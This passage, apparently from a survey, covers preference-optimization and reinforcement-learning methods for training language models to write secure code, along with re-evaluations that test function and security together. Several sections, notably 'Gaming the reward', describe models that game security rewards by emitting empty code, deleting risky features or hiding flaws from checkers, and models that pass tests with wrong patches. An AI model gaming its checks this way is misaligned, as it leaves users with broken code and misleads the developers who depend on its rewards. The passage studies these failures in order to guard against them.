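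The quality and quantity of ProSec's data contributed about equally to its improvement over SafeCoder's. On a subset of the tests, training on SafeCoder's data left 33.1% of programs vulnerable, compared with 28.9% for a sample of ProSec's data of the same size and 25.0% for the full set. Repeated repair with the analyser, without any training, needed five rounds to come close to the full set's result (26.3%) and surpassed it after ten (19.4%).

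These results have the same weakness as many in earlier sections. The same analyser selected the training pairs and judged the security of the final programs, and the researchers used different tasks to test whether programs worked than to test whether they were secure. The share of programs that both worked and were secure is therefore unknown.

### Localized Preference Optimization

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary preference losses are spread too widely over the code, because a secure program and its insecure counterpart differ in only a few places. The paper introduces a dataset, DiSCo, and Localized Preference Optimization (LPO), a loss that concentrates on those places.

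GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one being trained, generated the pairs in DiSCo. The researchers combined 534 security issues, taken from MITRE's catalogue and the documentation of CodeQL and Bandit, with 75 Python libraries. Each prompt named an issue and a library and asked for an insecure program, a minimally changed secure version, an explanation of each, and a short request that both programs would satisfy.

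CodeQL or Bandit still found problems in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. GPT-4o revised these once using the analysers' reports, which lowered the share to 12.7%. The final dataset has 9,987 examples and covers 431 CWEs.

Training has two stages. In the first, SFT teaches the model to write a short security analysis before the secure program. It names a likely weakness and explains what an insecure and a secure version would look like. The second stage applies LPO. As in SVEN, the mask *mₜ* is 1 for tokens that differ between the two programs and 0 for all others. The loss is

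L = −log σ(Δ − γ) − α Σ (1 − mₜ) log P(y₊,ₜ)

Δ = (β / |y₊|) Σ mₜ log P(y₊,ₜ) − (β / |y₋|) Σ mₜ log P(y₋,ₜ)

The first term is SimPO restricted to the changed tokens. The second is a regulariser that applies the ordinary SFT loss to all other tokens of the secure answer, to preserve the model's ability to write code. Hasan and colleagues set *β* to 10, *γ* to 5.4 and *α* to 0.05.

They tested four models on SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python tasks. A program counted as insecure if CodeQL or Bandit found any problem, not just the one the task was designed to provoke. The last two columns give the share of HumanEval exercises solved.

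| Model | Insecure, original | SFT | DPO | SimPO | LPO | Solved, SFT | Solved, LPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.0% | 29.3% | 27.5% | 28.8% | 20.9% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6% | 31.1% | 29.9% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6% | 27.4% | 27.8% | 27.6% | 14.7% | 37.1% | 28.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3% | 31.6% | 31.8% | 32.0% | 11.4% | 38.2% | 38.9% |

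SFT on DiSCo produced more than half of the improvement for all four models. DPO and SimPO added almost nothing, but LPO lowered the insecure share by a further 8 to 20 percentage points. LPO also lowered Mistral's HumanEval score by 8 points, and on MBXP, a second programming benchmark, all four models solved fewer exercises after LPO than after SFT.

SimPO can work on code even though it failed here, since ProSec achieved large reductions with it. ProSec's pairs came from the target model and included ordinary tasks, while DiSCo's came from GPT-4o, and the models had already been trained on the secure example in each pair. Either difference could explain why the results differed.

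To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time for StarCoder2:

| Version | Insecure, SecurityEval | Solved, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Full LPO | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Loss on all tokens | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| No regulariser | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| No security analysis | 12.2% | 18.8% |
| No SFT beforehand | 12.1% | 35.5% |

Restricting the loss to the changed tokens accounts for nearly all the gain in security over SFT. The regulariser and the written analysis mainly help preserve the code's functionality. In another test, the researchers removed from the training data every CWE that occurs in SecurityEval or a second benchmark. The share of insecure code on SecurityEval was then 16.6%, still far below the original 56.3%.

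Wang and colleagues later provided a stricter test of the loss, because they measured function and security on the same programs. They trained on SVEN's 803 pairs instead of DiSCo, without the security analysis, and used the 17 CodeGuard+ tasks described in the previous section. Their study focuses on adding and subtracting weight changes, but its results also include models trained with LPO alone:

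| Model | Combined rate, original | LPO alone | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0% | 80.2% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6% | 63.1% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1% | 64.0% | 79.3% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2% | 65.2% | 64.5% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2% | 64.2% | 68.0% |

LPO raised the combined rate of five of the six models, with an average gain of 6 points across all six, but SafeCoder did better on four. SafeCoder had far more training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss function. The results do show that LPO's large reductions in analyser warnings do not guarantee an equally large gain in working, secure code.

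### Branching at the risky point

*Tree-like Self-Play* makes a localised comparison without a mask. In *Learn from Your Mistakes*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 1,353 repaired C and C++ functions and had a language model mark the places where a programmer could easily introduce a flaw. In a function that copies text safely with `strncpy`, one such place is just before `strncpy`, where a model might choose the unsafe `strcpy` instead.

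The model in training receives the secure program up to that point and writes its own continuation. The original program becomes the preferred answer and the new version becomes the rejected one. Both have the same opening, so the opening cancels out in the DPO-style loss. After each round, the updated model becomes the reference model and writes new continuations.

On SecurityEval, 75.8% of the programs written by a version of CodeLlama-7B trained on Python examples passed CodeQL's checks, compared with 55.0% for the original model, 57.0% for SFT, 73.7% for SafeCoder and 69.6% for self-play without the marked places. The lead over SafeCoder amounts to two or three of the 121 tasks. HumanEval scores hardly changed.

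When the researchers trained the models on C and C++ and tested them on other weaknesses, the number of vulnerabilities fell from 64 to 34 for CodeLlama, but only from 30 to 26 and from 37 to 32 for two Qwen models. The method worked best when the mistake and its consequence were close together. It did poorly on flaws such as using memory after it has been released (CWE-416), where the two can be far apart.

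The published algorithm also treats every new continuation as insecure without checking it. As the model improves, more of its continuations will be secure, and training will push it away from some of the secure ones.

### When both probabilities fall

A preference loss falls when the secure program becomes more probable relative to the insecure one, even if both become less probable. Log-ratios of −2 for the secure program and −3 for the insecure one give the same DPO loss as +0.4 and −0.6, although at −2 the secure program is only 14% as probable as it was before training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this decline likelihood displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same decline on test data, so it is not confined to the training pairs.

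The lost probability has to go somewhere, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that it shifts to answers outside the training data. For `find_user`, suppose the model gives these probabilities to the next token:

| Token | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question mark (preferred) | 20% | 15% |
| Quotation mark (rejected) | 70% | 5% |
| Percent sign (in neither program) | 10% | 80% |

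The DPO loss on this token alone falls from 0.69 to 0.58, as it would if training were working, but the model chooses the secure token less often. The percent sign may begin another insecure way of inserting the name.

In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the shift could reverse the intended behaviour. Training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" raised the probability of "Yes" and lowered that of "No" from 85% to a low of 1%, averaged over ten runs. Preference training meant to make Llama 3 8B refuse more harmful requests instead reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%.

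Their analysis links the effect to similarity between the two answers. They measure this with a score,

CHES = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖²,

where *H₊* and *H₋* are sums of the model's final activations over the tokens of each answer. The first term is large when the two sums point in the same direction, and the second subtracts the squared length of *H₊*. Removing pairs with high scores prevented the loss of refusals better than adding an SFT term did. This remedy is awkward for secure code, where a small difference between the two programs is what makes a pair informative.

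LPO only partly solves the problem. The mask removes pressure on shared tokens and the regulariser keeps them probable, but the regulariser does not cover the secure program's changed tokens. Log-probabilities are never positive, so Δ can reach the margin of 5.4 only if the insecure tokens become very improbable. In a 35-token program, their log-probabilities would have to sum to about −19 or less. The objective does not require the probability lost by the insecure tokens to go to the secure ones.

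The results for the model trained without the regulariser are consistent with this kind of shift. Its programs had the fewest warnings, but it solved 11.5 percentage points fewer exercises, and Hasan and colleagues saw incoherent code and code that did not parse.

ProSec has no SFT term, but its ordinary pairs target normal programs that lose probability during security training. When Xu, Su and colleagues used only 10% of these pairs, the vulnerable share fell to 5.9%, but the share of general tasks solved also fell, from 42.8% to 15.3%. With 70% of the pairs, the vulnerable share was 25.6% and the model solved 45.1% of general tasks. This is good evidence that the ordinary pairs preserve the model's ability to solve general tasks, but it does not show whether the secure programs became more probable. The general problem remains open, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex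 f-Divergences* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to change the loss.

### Learning length and style

Secure programs often have extra checks, so a model can lower the loss by learning to favour longer, more defensive code. In DiSCo, the secure programs average 20.4 lines and the insecure ones 17.8. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, cites earlier evidence that training on human preferences makes answers longer, but notes that researchers had not directly studied this effect on code quality.

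SimPO's division by length may help. On ProSec's data, SimPO left 25.4% of programs vulnerable and DPO left 34.7%, and Xu, Su and colleagues suggest this division (length normalisation) as one reason. The comparison is weak evidence because they tuned only SimPO's settings extensively.

LPO's mask marks everything that differs between the secure and insecure versions, including differences in style. In one published DiSCo pair, the secure version removes an outdated encryption protocol, but it also adds a time limit and wraps the request in error handling. The mask marks all of these changes as relevant to security. The insecure version also passes an argument that the library's function does not accept, so it would crash. A model could learn from this pair to prefer error handling, or simply code that works. Hasan and colleagues found that their trained models sometimes added unnecessary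 error handling.

ProSec's ordinary pairs deal with the problem more directly. The same security fix is the preferred answer for a risky task and the rejected answer for a harmless one, so a model that adds the fix everywhere gets the second comparison wrong.

### Wrong labels and blind spots

Preference training can work even when some labels are wrong. When Hasan and colleagues skipped the revision of DiSCo, 37.4% of the preferred programs had warnings, and 30.7% of the LPO-trained model's programs on SecurityEval were insecure, barely better than with SFT alone. With revision, 12.7% of the preferred programs had warnings and the insecure share fell to 11.4%. Deleting the remaining flagged pairs made no difference. Two further rounds of revision lowered the share of flagged programs to 9.4% but made the code needlessly complicated, and the trained model did slightly worse on both security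 and function.

These figures count only errors that CodeQL and Bandit can detect. ProSec never rejects a program for a flaw that the analyser misses, and a preferred program can contain such a flaw. If a model writes `delete_invoice` with an unsafe query and then repairs the query, the preferred version may still let users delete other people's invoices, and training makes the model more likely to write that version. Even on RiskyPy, whose tasks favour analysers, Lunghi and colleagues found that the analysers missed 6% to 20% of the insecure programs.

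DiSCo is more likely to cover such flaws, because its list of issues includes weaknesses from MITRE's catalogue that both analysers may miss. But Hasan and colleagues judged the results with the same two analysers, so the benefit would not show up in their scores.

Labels from a language model are not a safe substitute for labels from executed tests. Nechnech and colleagues split programs into functions and labelled each function as correct or incorrect. A language model used as a judge reported too many failures, and training on its labels gave worse results than training on labels from tests. Function-level labelling could also use security tests if developers had enough of them.

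Developers can also create the flaw themselves, as *RAPO-Sol* does. Deleting the ownership check from a correct version of `delete_invoice` produces a secure and insecure pair without an analyser having to find the missing check. This method needs a supply of programs whose checks are known to be correct.

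## Reinforcement learning with security rewards

Developers build preference pairs before training starts, so the pairs may show mistakes that the model soon stops making. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes new programs throughout training and a checker scores each one, so the feedback is always about the model's current code. Tree-like Self-Play also generates new programs in every round, but it counts them all as insecure without checking them. RL needs a way to recognise a secure program, but not an example of one for each task. The model must still sometimes write a secure program, because training can only reinforce programs that the model has sampled.

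### One update with four programs

Most recent security work uses GRPO, the method that Li and colleagues used to train a vulnerability detector. The code-writing model produces several programs for each request, and training makes those with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. The size of each change depends on the program's advantage, which is how many standard deviations its reward is from the group's mean.

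Suppose the model writes four programs for the `find_user` request, and each scores 1 or 0 for function and 1 or 0 for security. The reward can be the average of the two scores or their product:

| Program | Function | Security | Average | Advantage | Product | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a query parameter | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Joins the name into the query | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
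| Empty function | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Joins the name and misspells a column | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

GRPO gives every token in a program the same advantage, as *Ockhamareto* (2026) points out in a study of test generation. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the updates to an opening that all the programs share nearly cancel out, and training acts mainly on the tokens where the programs differ.

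GRPO and its predecessor PPO also limit how far one batch of programs can move the model. For a token with advantage *A*, both maximise

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where *ρ* is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the program, and "clip" keeps *ρ* within the stated range. With *ε* = 0.2, a question mark that started at 20% brings no further gain once its probability reaches 24%.

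### Adding and multiplying the scores

In the table, the average gives an empty function as much reward as a working but insecure one. If a model's real attempts work with probability *q* and are secure with probability *s*, their expected reward is (q + s)/2, while an empty function always gets 0.5. An empty function therefore gets more reward whenever q + s is below 1. For example, if a model's real attempts work 40% of the time and are secure 50% of the time, their expected reward is 0.45. With the product, an empty function gets no reward because it fails the functional tests.

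*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compared the sum and product of two scores on other programming tasks, one from tests and one from a model that detects unnatural solutions. On a task where cheating the tests was easy, the sum still rewarded cheating, but the product fell to zero once the model detected it. On bug fixing, the choice made little difference.

Multiplying the function and security scores gives a working but insecure program no more reward than a broken one. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem when the second goal is speed, because a correct but slow program can receive the reward for failure. If no program in a group is both functional and secure, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Adding the scores would at least favour the programs that work. One compromise is to multiply the function score by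 (1 + security score)/2, which gives an empty function 0, a working but insecure program 0.5 and a working, secure program 1.

Combining rewards can also make a model perform worse than using either one alone. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), DiffuCoder solved 65.2% of HumanEval exercises before RL, 62.2% after training with a reward for correct formatting, 59.1% with a reward for passing tests, and 47.6% with the sum of the two. DiffuCoder refines a whole program at once. The drop was much smaller for an ordinary model in the same study, which writes from left to right.

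### SecureCodeRL

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use a weighted sum:

R = 0.6 × R_function + 0.4 × R_security.

The security score is 1 if Bandit finds no problems and falls towards 0 as it finds more. The function score gives partial credit, because small models fail every test on most tasks and would learn little from a reward for passing tests alone. A program scores 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints something. It can gain up to another 0.4, in proportion to the share of tests it passes.

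An empty program is valid Python and runs without an error, so it earns 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.64. A program that always prints "0" earns at least 0.76. A program that passes every test but has the maximum Bandit penalty earns only 0.60. The partial credit therefore increases the incentive to write trivial programs, although a working program without warnings still earns the most.

Sijwali and Saha tested the method on DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B with 20 competitive programming problems. The share of valid Python programs rose from 45% after SFT to 60% after RL, and one program passed at least one test. Bandit flagged no issues in code from any version of the model, even before RL, so the experiment provides no evidence of a security gain. Competitive programming is also a poor test of security, because most problems only involve reading numbers and printing an answer.

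### PurpCode

*PurpCode* trains a model to write a short security analysis before its code. It starts with SFT because applying RL directly to the original model did not work in a preliminary experiment, as the model could not produce analyses good enough to reinforce.

In this first stage, called rule learning, the model receives each request with general safety guidelines and hints about the weaknesses it tends to provoke. For a program that loads YAML, the analysis should recommend the safe loader. The model writes eight answers, and checkers discard those that fail. The model then trains on one of the remaining answers without seeing the hints, so that it learns to recall the rules itself. This stage uses about 32,000 requests, including ordinary programming tasks.

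The RL stage uses about 143,000 requests, and the type of request determines how the response is scored. Amazon's analyser CodeGuru checks the code written for 78,000 security tasks, and functional tests check the code for 46,000 ordinary programming tasks. A language model judges responses to the rest, which are malicious requests and harmless questions about security. Training therefore rewards working code and secure code mostly on different tasks.

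*PurpCode* at first gave the full reward on security tasks whenever CodeGuru found nothing, and the model learned to write no code. It now gives 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for insecure code. Refusals are rewarded because the model should refuse malicious requests. If a group contains one secure program, one refusal and two insecure programs, the refusal has an advantage of +0.77, so training makes refusing more likely. If the other three responses are all secure programs, the refusal's advantage is −1.73. The reward therefore encourages refusals mainly on tasks where the model still writes insecure code.

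In practice, the model did not refuse more. On 589 harmless requests that mention security topics, the share it answered with secure code rose from 83.9% to 97.3%. These are other results for the 14-billion-parameter version, based on Qwen2.5:

| Measure | Original | After rule learning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, CyberSecEval (judged by CodeGuru) | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Secure, CodeLMSec (judged by CodeQL) | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
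| Working and secure, CWEval in Python | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Solved, HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| Solved, MBPP+ | 68.5% | 64.0% | 66.4% |

CodeLMSec is scored with CodeQL, which played no part in the reward, so the result shows that the gain does not depend on CodeGuru alone. But CodeLMSec does not test whether programs work. SafeCoder, applied to the same original model, reached 97.9% on CodeLMSec but 20% on CWEval. PurpCode's combined rate on CWEval did not change during RL, and its total gain of 4 percentage points appears to come from a single task out of 25.

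The 32-billion-parameter version also scored 48% on CWEval, while o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored between 75% and 84%. So although the 32B model outperformed these models in analyser-based tests, it did not produce more code that was both functional and secure. *PurpCode* attributes the lower CWEval score to weaker general coding ability, which is plausible.

### SecCoderX

Analysers cover a limited set of weaknesses, and some need code that compiles. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecCoderX, which instead uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained to check a program for one named CWE. The reward model averaged 81% recall and 59% precision on four detection benchmarks.

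To create tasks, they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro vulnerable functions from existing datasets and asked it to imagine projects that might contain similar code. It then wrote requests that could lead to the same weakness. This produced 24,000 requests covering 24 CWEs in five languages. Each request comes with its CWE, which the reward model uses to check the program, but a program can earn the full reward while containing a different flaw.

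Writing functional tests for all these tasks would be expensive. SecCoderX instead compares each new program with the answer the model gave before RL:

R = F + V + L + V × L × (1 + S)

- *F* is 1 if the program is in a correctly marked code block.
- *V* is 2 if the reward model finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise.
- *L* is 1 if the program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original answer, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise.
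- *S* measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the original program's structure remains. It ignores names.

Some example programs show how the terms combine:

| Program | V | L | S | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small security fix | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Original insecure program | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Secure, but 40% shorter | 2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Empty program | 2 | −2 | 0.0 | −3.0 |

The product term widens the gap between an empty program and the original insecure one. With the plain sum *F* + *V* + *L*, the empty program would earn 1, only one point less than the insecure program. When *L* is negative, the formula has the odd side effect of lowering the reward for keeping more of the original structure. The 40% shorter program would earn 1.5 instead of 0.9 if it shared no structure with the original.

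A more serious limitation is that code with a similar structure can behave differently. A version of `find_user` that uses a query parameter but searches the wrong table would earn nearly the full reward. The reward also encourages the model to keep the structure of an original answer that did not work. Similarity alone is a weak training signal. When Ouyang and colleagues rewarded only similarity to a reference program, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval score fell from 88.4% to 86.6%, whereas rewarding passed tests raised it to 91.5%.

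CWEval provides an independent check, since its tests were not part of the reward. In this table, the function score is the average share of tests passed, and the last column counts that share only for secure programs:

| Model | Secure | Function score | Function score, secure programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 23.5% → 24.4% | 42.5% → 44.9% | 19.0% → 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32.8% → 42.0% | 59.1% → 56.5% | 30.4% → 34.3% |
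| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 33.6% → 38.7% | 60.2% → 56.1% | 32.9% → 34.3% |

The Qwen models made real but small gains, and both lost some functionality on these tasks, which undercuts the paper's claim that SecCoderX makes code more secure without reducing functionality. The last measure rose by 3 to 5 points on CyberSecEval, but Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether those programs worked. All three models solved 2 to 3 percentage points more HumanEval+ exercises, so their general coding ability did not decline.

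When Wu, Du and colleagues removed the structure term for the 7B model, the average function score over both security benchmarks fell by 5.6 points, while the secure share rose by 2.0 points and the combined measure by 0.5. The term therefore preserves functionality, but it also seems to discourage some useful repairs.

### Rewards for individual tokens

A reward for the whole program gives the protective question mark in `find_user` the same credit as a variable name. Quan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, introduced SRCode to make the reward more precise. A large teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, reads each new program and marks the tokens that implement a protection. Token *j* then receives

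rⱼ = r_original + 0.2 × mⱼ − p / T,

where *r_original* comes from a separate reward model, *mⱼ* is 1 for marked tokens and 0 for others, and *T* is the number of tokens. The penalty *p* is zero if the teacher finds no vulnerability and at most 0.2 otherwise. SRCode spreads the penalty over the whole program because a missing check has no token to blame.

SRCode uses PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward still to come. Let *Vⱼ* be its prediction just before token *j*. The difference between what happened and what the network expected is

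δⱼ = rⱼ + γ Vⱼ₊₁ − Vⱼ,

and the token's advantage is δⱼ + γλ δⱼ₊₁ + (γλ)² δⱼ₊₂ + …, where *γ* and *λ* are constants between 0 and 1. If the network expects a further reward of 0.5 both before and after the question mark, and *γ* is 1, the token's bonus of 0.2 gives δ = 0.2. Earlier tokens receive part of this credit, so training also reinforces the choices that led to the protection.

These rewards could encourage unnecessary checks. Five marked tokens add 1.0 to the reward, while a vulnerability lowers the whole program's reward by at most 0.2. A program with many protective tokens and one remaining flaw can therefore receive a higher reward than a short, secure program.

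Quan and colleagues built 2,500 tasks from real C and C++ vulnerabilities. The model first learned to detect and repair flaws through SFT, then practised writing secure code with RL. They tested versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with different parts of the training:

| Training | Working and secure, CWEval in C and C++ | Secure, CodeLMSec |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 75.9% |
| SFT | 32.7% | 85.9% |
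| SFT and ordinary PPO | 30.8% | 83.9% |
| PPO with token rewards, no SFT | 34.6% | 86.7% |
| SFT and PPO with token rewards | 38.5% | 88.7% |

Ordinary PPO made the SFT model slightly worse on CWEval, but PPO with token rewards scored higher than the SFT model. These results are better evidence than an analyser score because the reward did not come from CWEval's tests. But the CWEval rates correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of about 52, so the token rewards' gain of 7.7 points is only four tasks.

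The full method also raised the combined rate on CWEval's Python tasks from 45.0% to 54.2%, although the training code was in C and C++. In C and C++, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B improved from 25.0% to 32.7%, but Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gained only 1.9 points. None of the three models got worse at general programming.

In one CWEval task, a function had to return −1 when a user supplied an invalid array index. The model trained with ordinary PPO wrote code that checked the index but called `exit()`, which would let a user shut down the whole program. The model trained with token rewards wrote the same check and returned −1.

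### Gaming the reward

The easiest way for a model to earn a security reward without writing a secure program is to output empty code, but it can also delete the risky feature. For example, a version of `find_user` that rejects every name containing an apostrophe resists the SQL injection shown earlier, but it cannot find anyone called O'Brien. PurpCode's security tasks have no functional tests to catch this. SecCoderX penalises large deletions, but a model can remove up to 30% of a program's lines without a length penalty. SecureCodeRL's tests would catch the problem only if they included a name with an apostrophe. SRCode has no specific safeguard and relies on the teacher and the reward model to detect it.

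A model can also write the flaw in a form that the checker does not recognise, such as the `f"..."` notation that evades the forbidden strings in constrained decoding. Reward models and teacher models do not depend on fixed patterns, but they also miss some flaws, and RL makes any program that exploits this more likely.

Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured this problem most clearly in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with GRPO, using the average of a functional test score and a security score as the reward. Only the security score differed between runs. It came from REAL (a method based on static analysis), the trained reward model SecCodePRM, their own system FALCON, or an average of two of these.

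FALCON attacks the program instead of judging its source code:

1. A language model writes scripts that call the program with malicious inputs. It does not have to predict the correct result.
2. Automatic checks discard scripts that replace the function under attack or carry out the dangerous operation themselves.
3. The remaining scripts run in an isolated environment, which records what the program does.
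4. Fixed rules look for crashes and 21 kinds of evidence that an attack succeeded.

During RL, a program loses its security reward only if one of these rules finds a successful attack. The table shows combined rates on held-out tasks, averaged over three training runs:

| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REAL | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| REAL and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
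| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and REAL | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0% | 77.3% |

The training reward rose in every run, but with REAL or SecCodePRM alone, the 3B model's combined rate eventually fell while its reward kept rising. A developer could not have detected this decline by watching only the reward. Averaging REAL and SecCodePRM did not help, perhaps because neither runs the program and both miss some of the same problems. Adding FALCON to either one did help, so both rewards still provide useful information.

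FALCON's reward still has loopholes. An empty function earns half the total reward because no attack succeeds against it, and a program that the attack scripts fail to test also counts as secure. Le and colleagues warn that reusing the same scripts during RL may teach a model to resist only those attacks.

Functional tests can also reward the wrong programs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) asked models to find code changes that pass a task's tests but behave differently from the correct solution. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. Some of these differences may be harmless, but the increase suggests that tests adequate for one model can be too weak for a later one. Developers therefore need to strengthen the tests as models improve, and to keep some tests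 out of the reward to check whether the gains are real.

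## How the approaches compare when function and security are tested together

Many of the security gains in the preceding sections come from studies that tested function on different tasks from those used for security, or not at all. The studies also used different datasets and analysers, which Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* makes the reported gains impossible to compare. Two re-evaluations each applied the same tests to several methods. Dai and colleagues checked four methods for function and security on the same programs. Kadam compared ten techniques using equal numbers of model calls, so that none could score better just by making more attempts.

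### Four methods on the same programs

Dai and colleagues retested four methods. SVEN and SafeCoder train the model, PromSec rewrites the request after a Bandit warning, and the fourth is constrained decoding, which they call CodeGuard+ after its benchmark. They used 1,140 general Python tasks from BigCodeBench and 1,201 security-related ones from SecCodePLT. BigCodeBench comes with functional tests. For SecCodePLT, they created about 7.5 tests per task by having a language model generate inputs, running the task's reference solution on them and recording the outputs.

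A program was good if it passed every functional test and CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit all found nothing wrong with it. The researchers also calculated a more lenient score, because a program that fails one test may need only a small correction. A program without warnings that passes a share *c* of its tests scores

(e^c − 1) / (e − 1),

so passing half the tests earns 0.38. A program with a warning scores zero.

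Dai and colleagues ran the methods on five open-weight models with about 1 to 16 billion parameters: StarCoder-1B, CodeLlama-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. On BigCodeBench, SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec all lowered the combined rate, and PromSec cut it by more than half for Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. On SecCodePLT, almost no combination of method and model raised the rate, but differences were hard to see because even GPT-4o passed all the tests for only 8.7% of the tasks. Dai and colleagues attribute this low pass rate to the difficulty of the tasks, but tests copied from one reference solution may also reject some correct programs.

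PromSec needs only black-box access, so they could also try it on two commercial models. These are the results on BigCodeBench, with a last column calculated from the other two:

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure, among working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.8% | 32.2% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with PromSec | 31.7% | 24.5% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 60.4% | 37.7% | 62% |
| GPT-4o with PromSec | 46.2% | 35.6% | 77% |

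PromSec produced some secure programs that the models had not written before. The published figures imply that it produced good programs for at least 50 tasks where GPT-4o's first attempt was not good, but spoiled at least 74 of the 430 good programs GPT-4o had already written. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it gained at least 33 good programs and lost at least 121.

### Removing the vulnerable code

To find out why the methods did so poorly, Dai and colleagues compared each program with the unmodified model's program for the same task. On BigCodeBench, the unmodified DeepSeek-Coder had written 222 programs that worked without warnings and 146 that worked but had warnings. For each method, they counted the programs that stopped working and had no warnings afterwards, and sorted by hand the ones that had been insecure before the change.

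| Method | Insecure before, broken without warnings after (of 146) | Of these, vulnerable code removed | Good before, broken without warnings after (of 222) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 | 132 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 | 63 |
| Constrained decoding | 31 | 21 | 88 |
| PromSec | 63 | 58 | 155 |

In one task, the program had to create several files, each containing a random number. DeepSeek-Coder's original program passed every test but used an outside value as a directory name without checking it, which allows path traversal (CWE-22). With constrained decoding, the model wrote only the import statements and the first line of the function, so the analysers had nothing to flag.

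Deleting vulnerable code accounted for 143 of the 183 cases in the table's first column of results. Most of the other 40 were nonsense (such as a single word repeated), code for a different task, incomplete programs, or programs with a vulnerability that the analysers missed.

These deletions raise the security score but don't lower the combined rate, because the original programs were insecure and had never counted towards it. The combined rate fell because the methods also broke programs that were already working and secure, and the researchers did not sort those by hand. SafeCoder broke 21% of Qwen2.5-Coder's good programs on BigCodeBench and 84% of Mistral's, while constrained decoding broke 17% and 9% respectively.

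The methods sometimes introduced vulnerabilities too. Without constrained decoding, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote code that safely copied a spreadsheet by reading it and writing its contents to a new file. With constrained decoding, its code put both file names into a `cp` shell command, so a malicious file name could run another command. On SecCodePLT, PromSec turned 10 of DeepSeek-Coder's 41 good programs into working programs with warnings.

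Constrained decoding was the only method that clearly raised a combined rate on BigCodeBench. It helped CodeLlama and Mistral but made DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder worse. The method had two advantages in this test. First, the researchers chose its constraints using the warnings on the unmodified model's program for the same task. A developer would have to generate and scan an extra draft to get those warnings. Second, the researchers corrected the indentation in code from CodeLlama and Mistral, the two models that improved. Most of that code was badly indented, and many of the programs would otherwise have failed because Python relies on indentation.

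Dai and colleagues used small and fairly old models to match the original papers. Security methods may break less code from stronger models. On BigCodeBench, PromSec broke 17% of GPT-4o's working programs, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 77% for Qwen2.5-Coder. The combined rates also depend on static analysers, and when the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that the analysers had missed many flaws and raised some false alarms.

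The results also depend on the choice of tasks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SafeCoder raised the combined rate of all six models, but the 17 tasks involved weaknesses that its training data covered. BigCodeBench consists mostly of ordinary programming tasks, so it better reveals the damage a method does elsewhere. More than one study has found a loss of function. Kadam reports that *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026), an audit of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, found that 37% to 60% of the programs rated secure did not work.

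### The case for equal budgets

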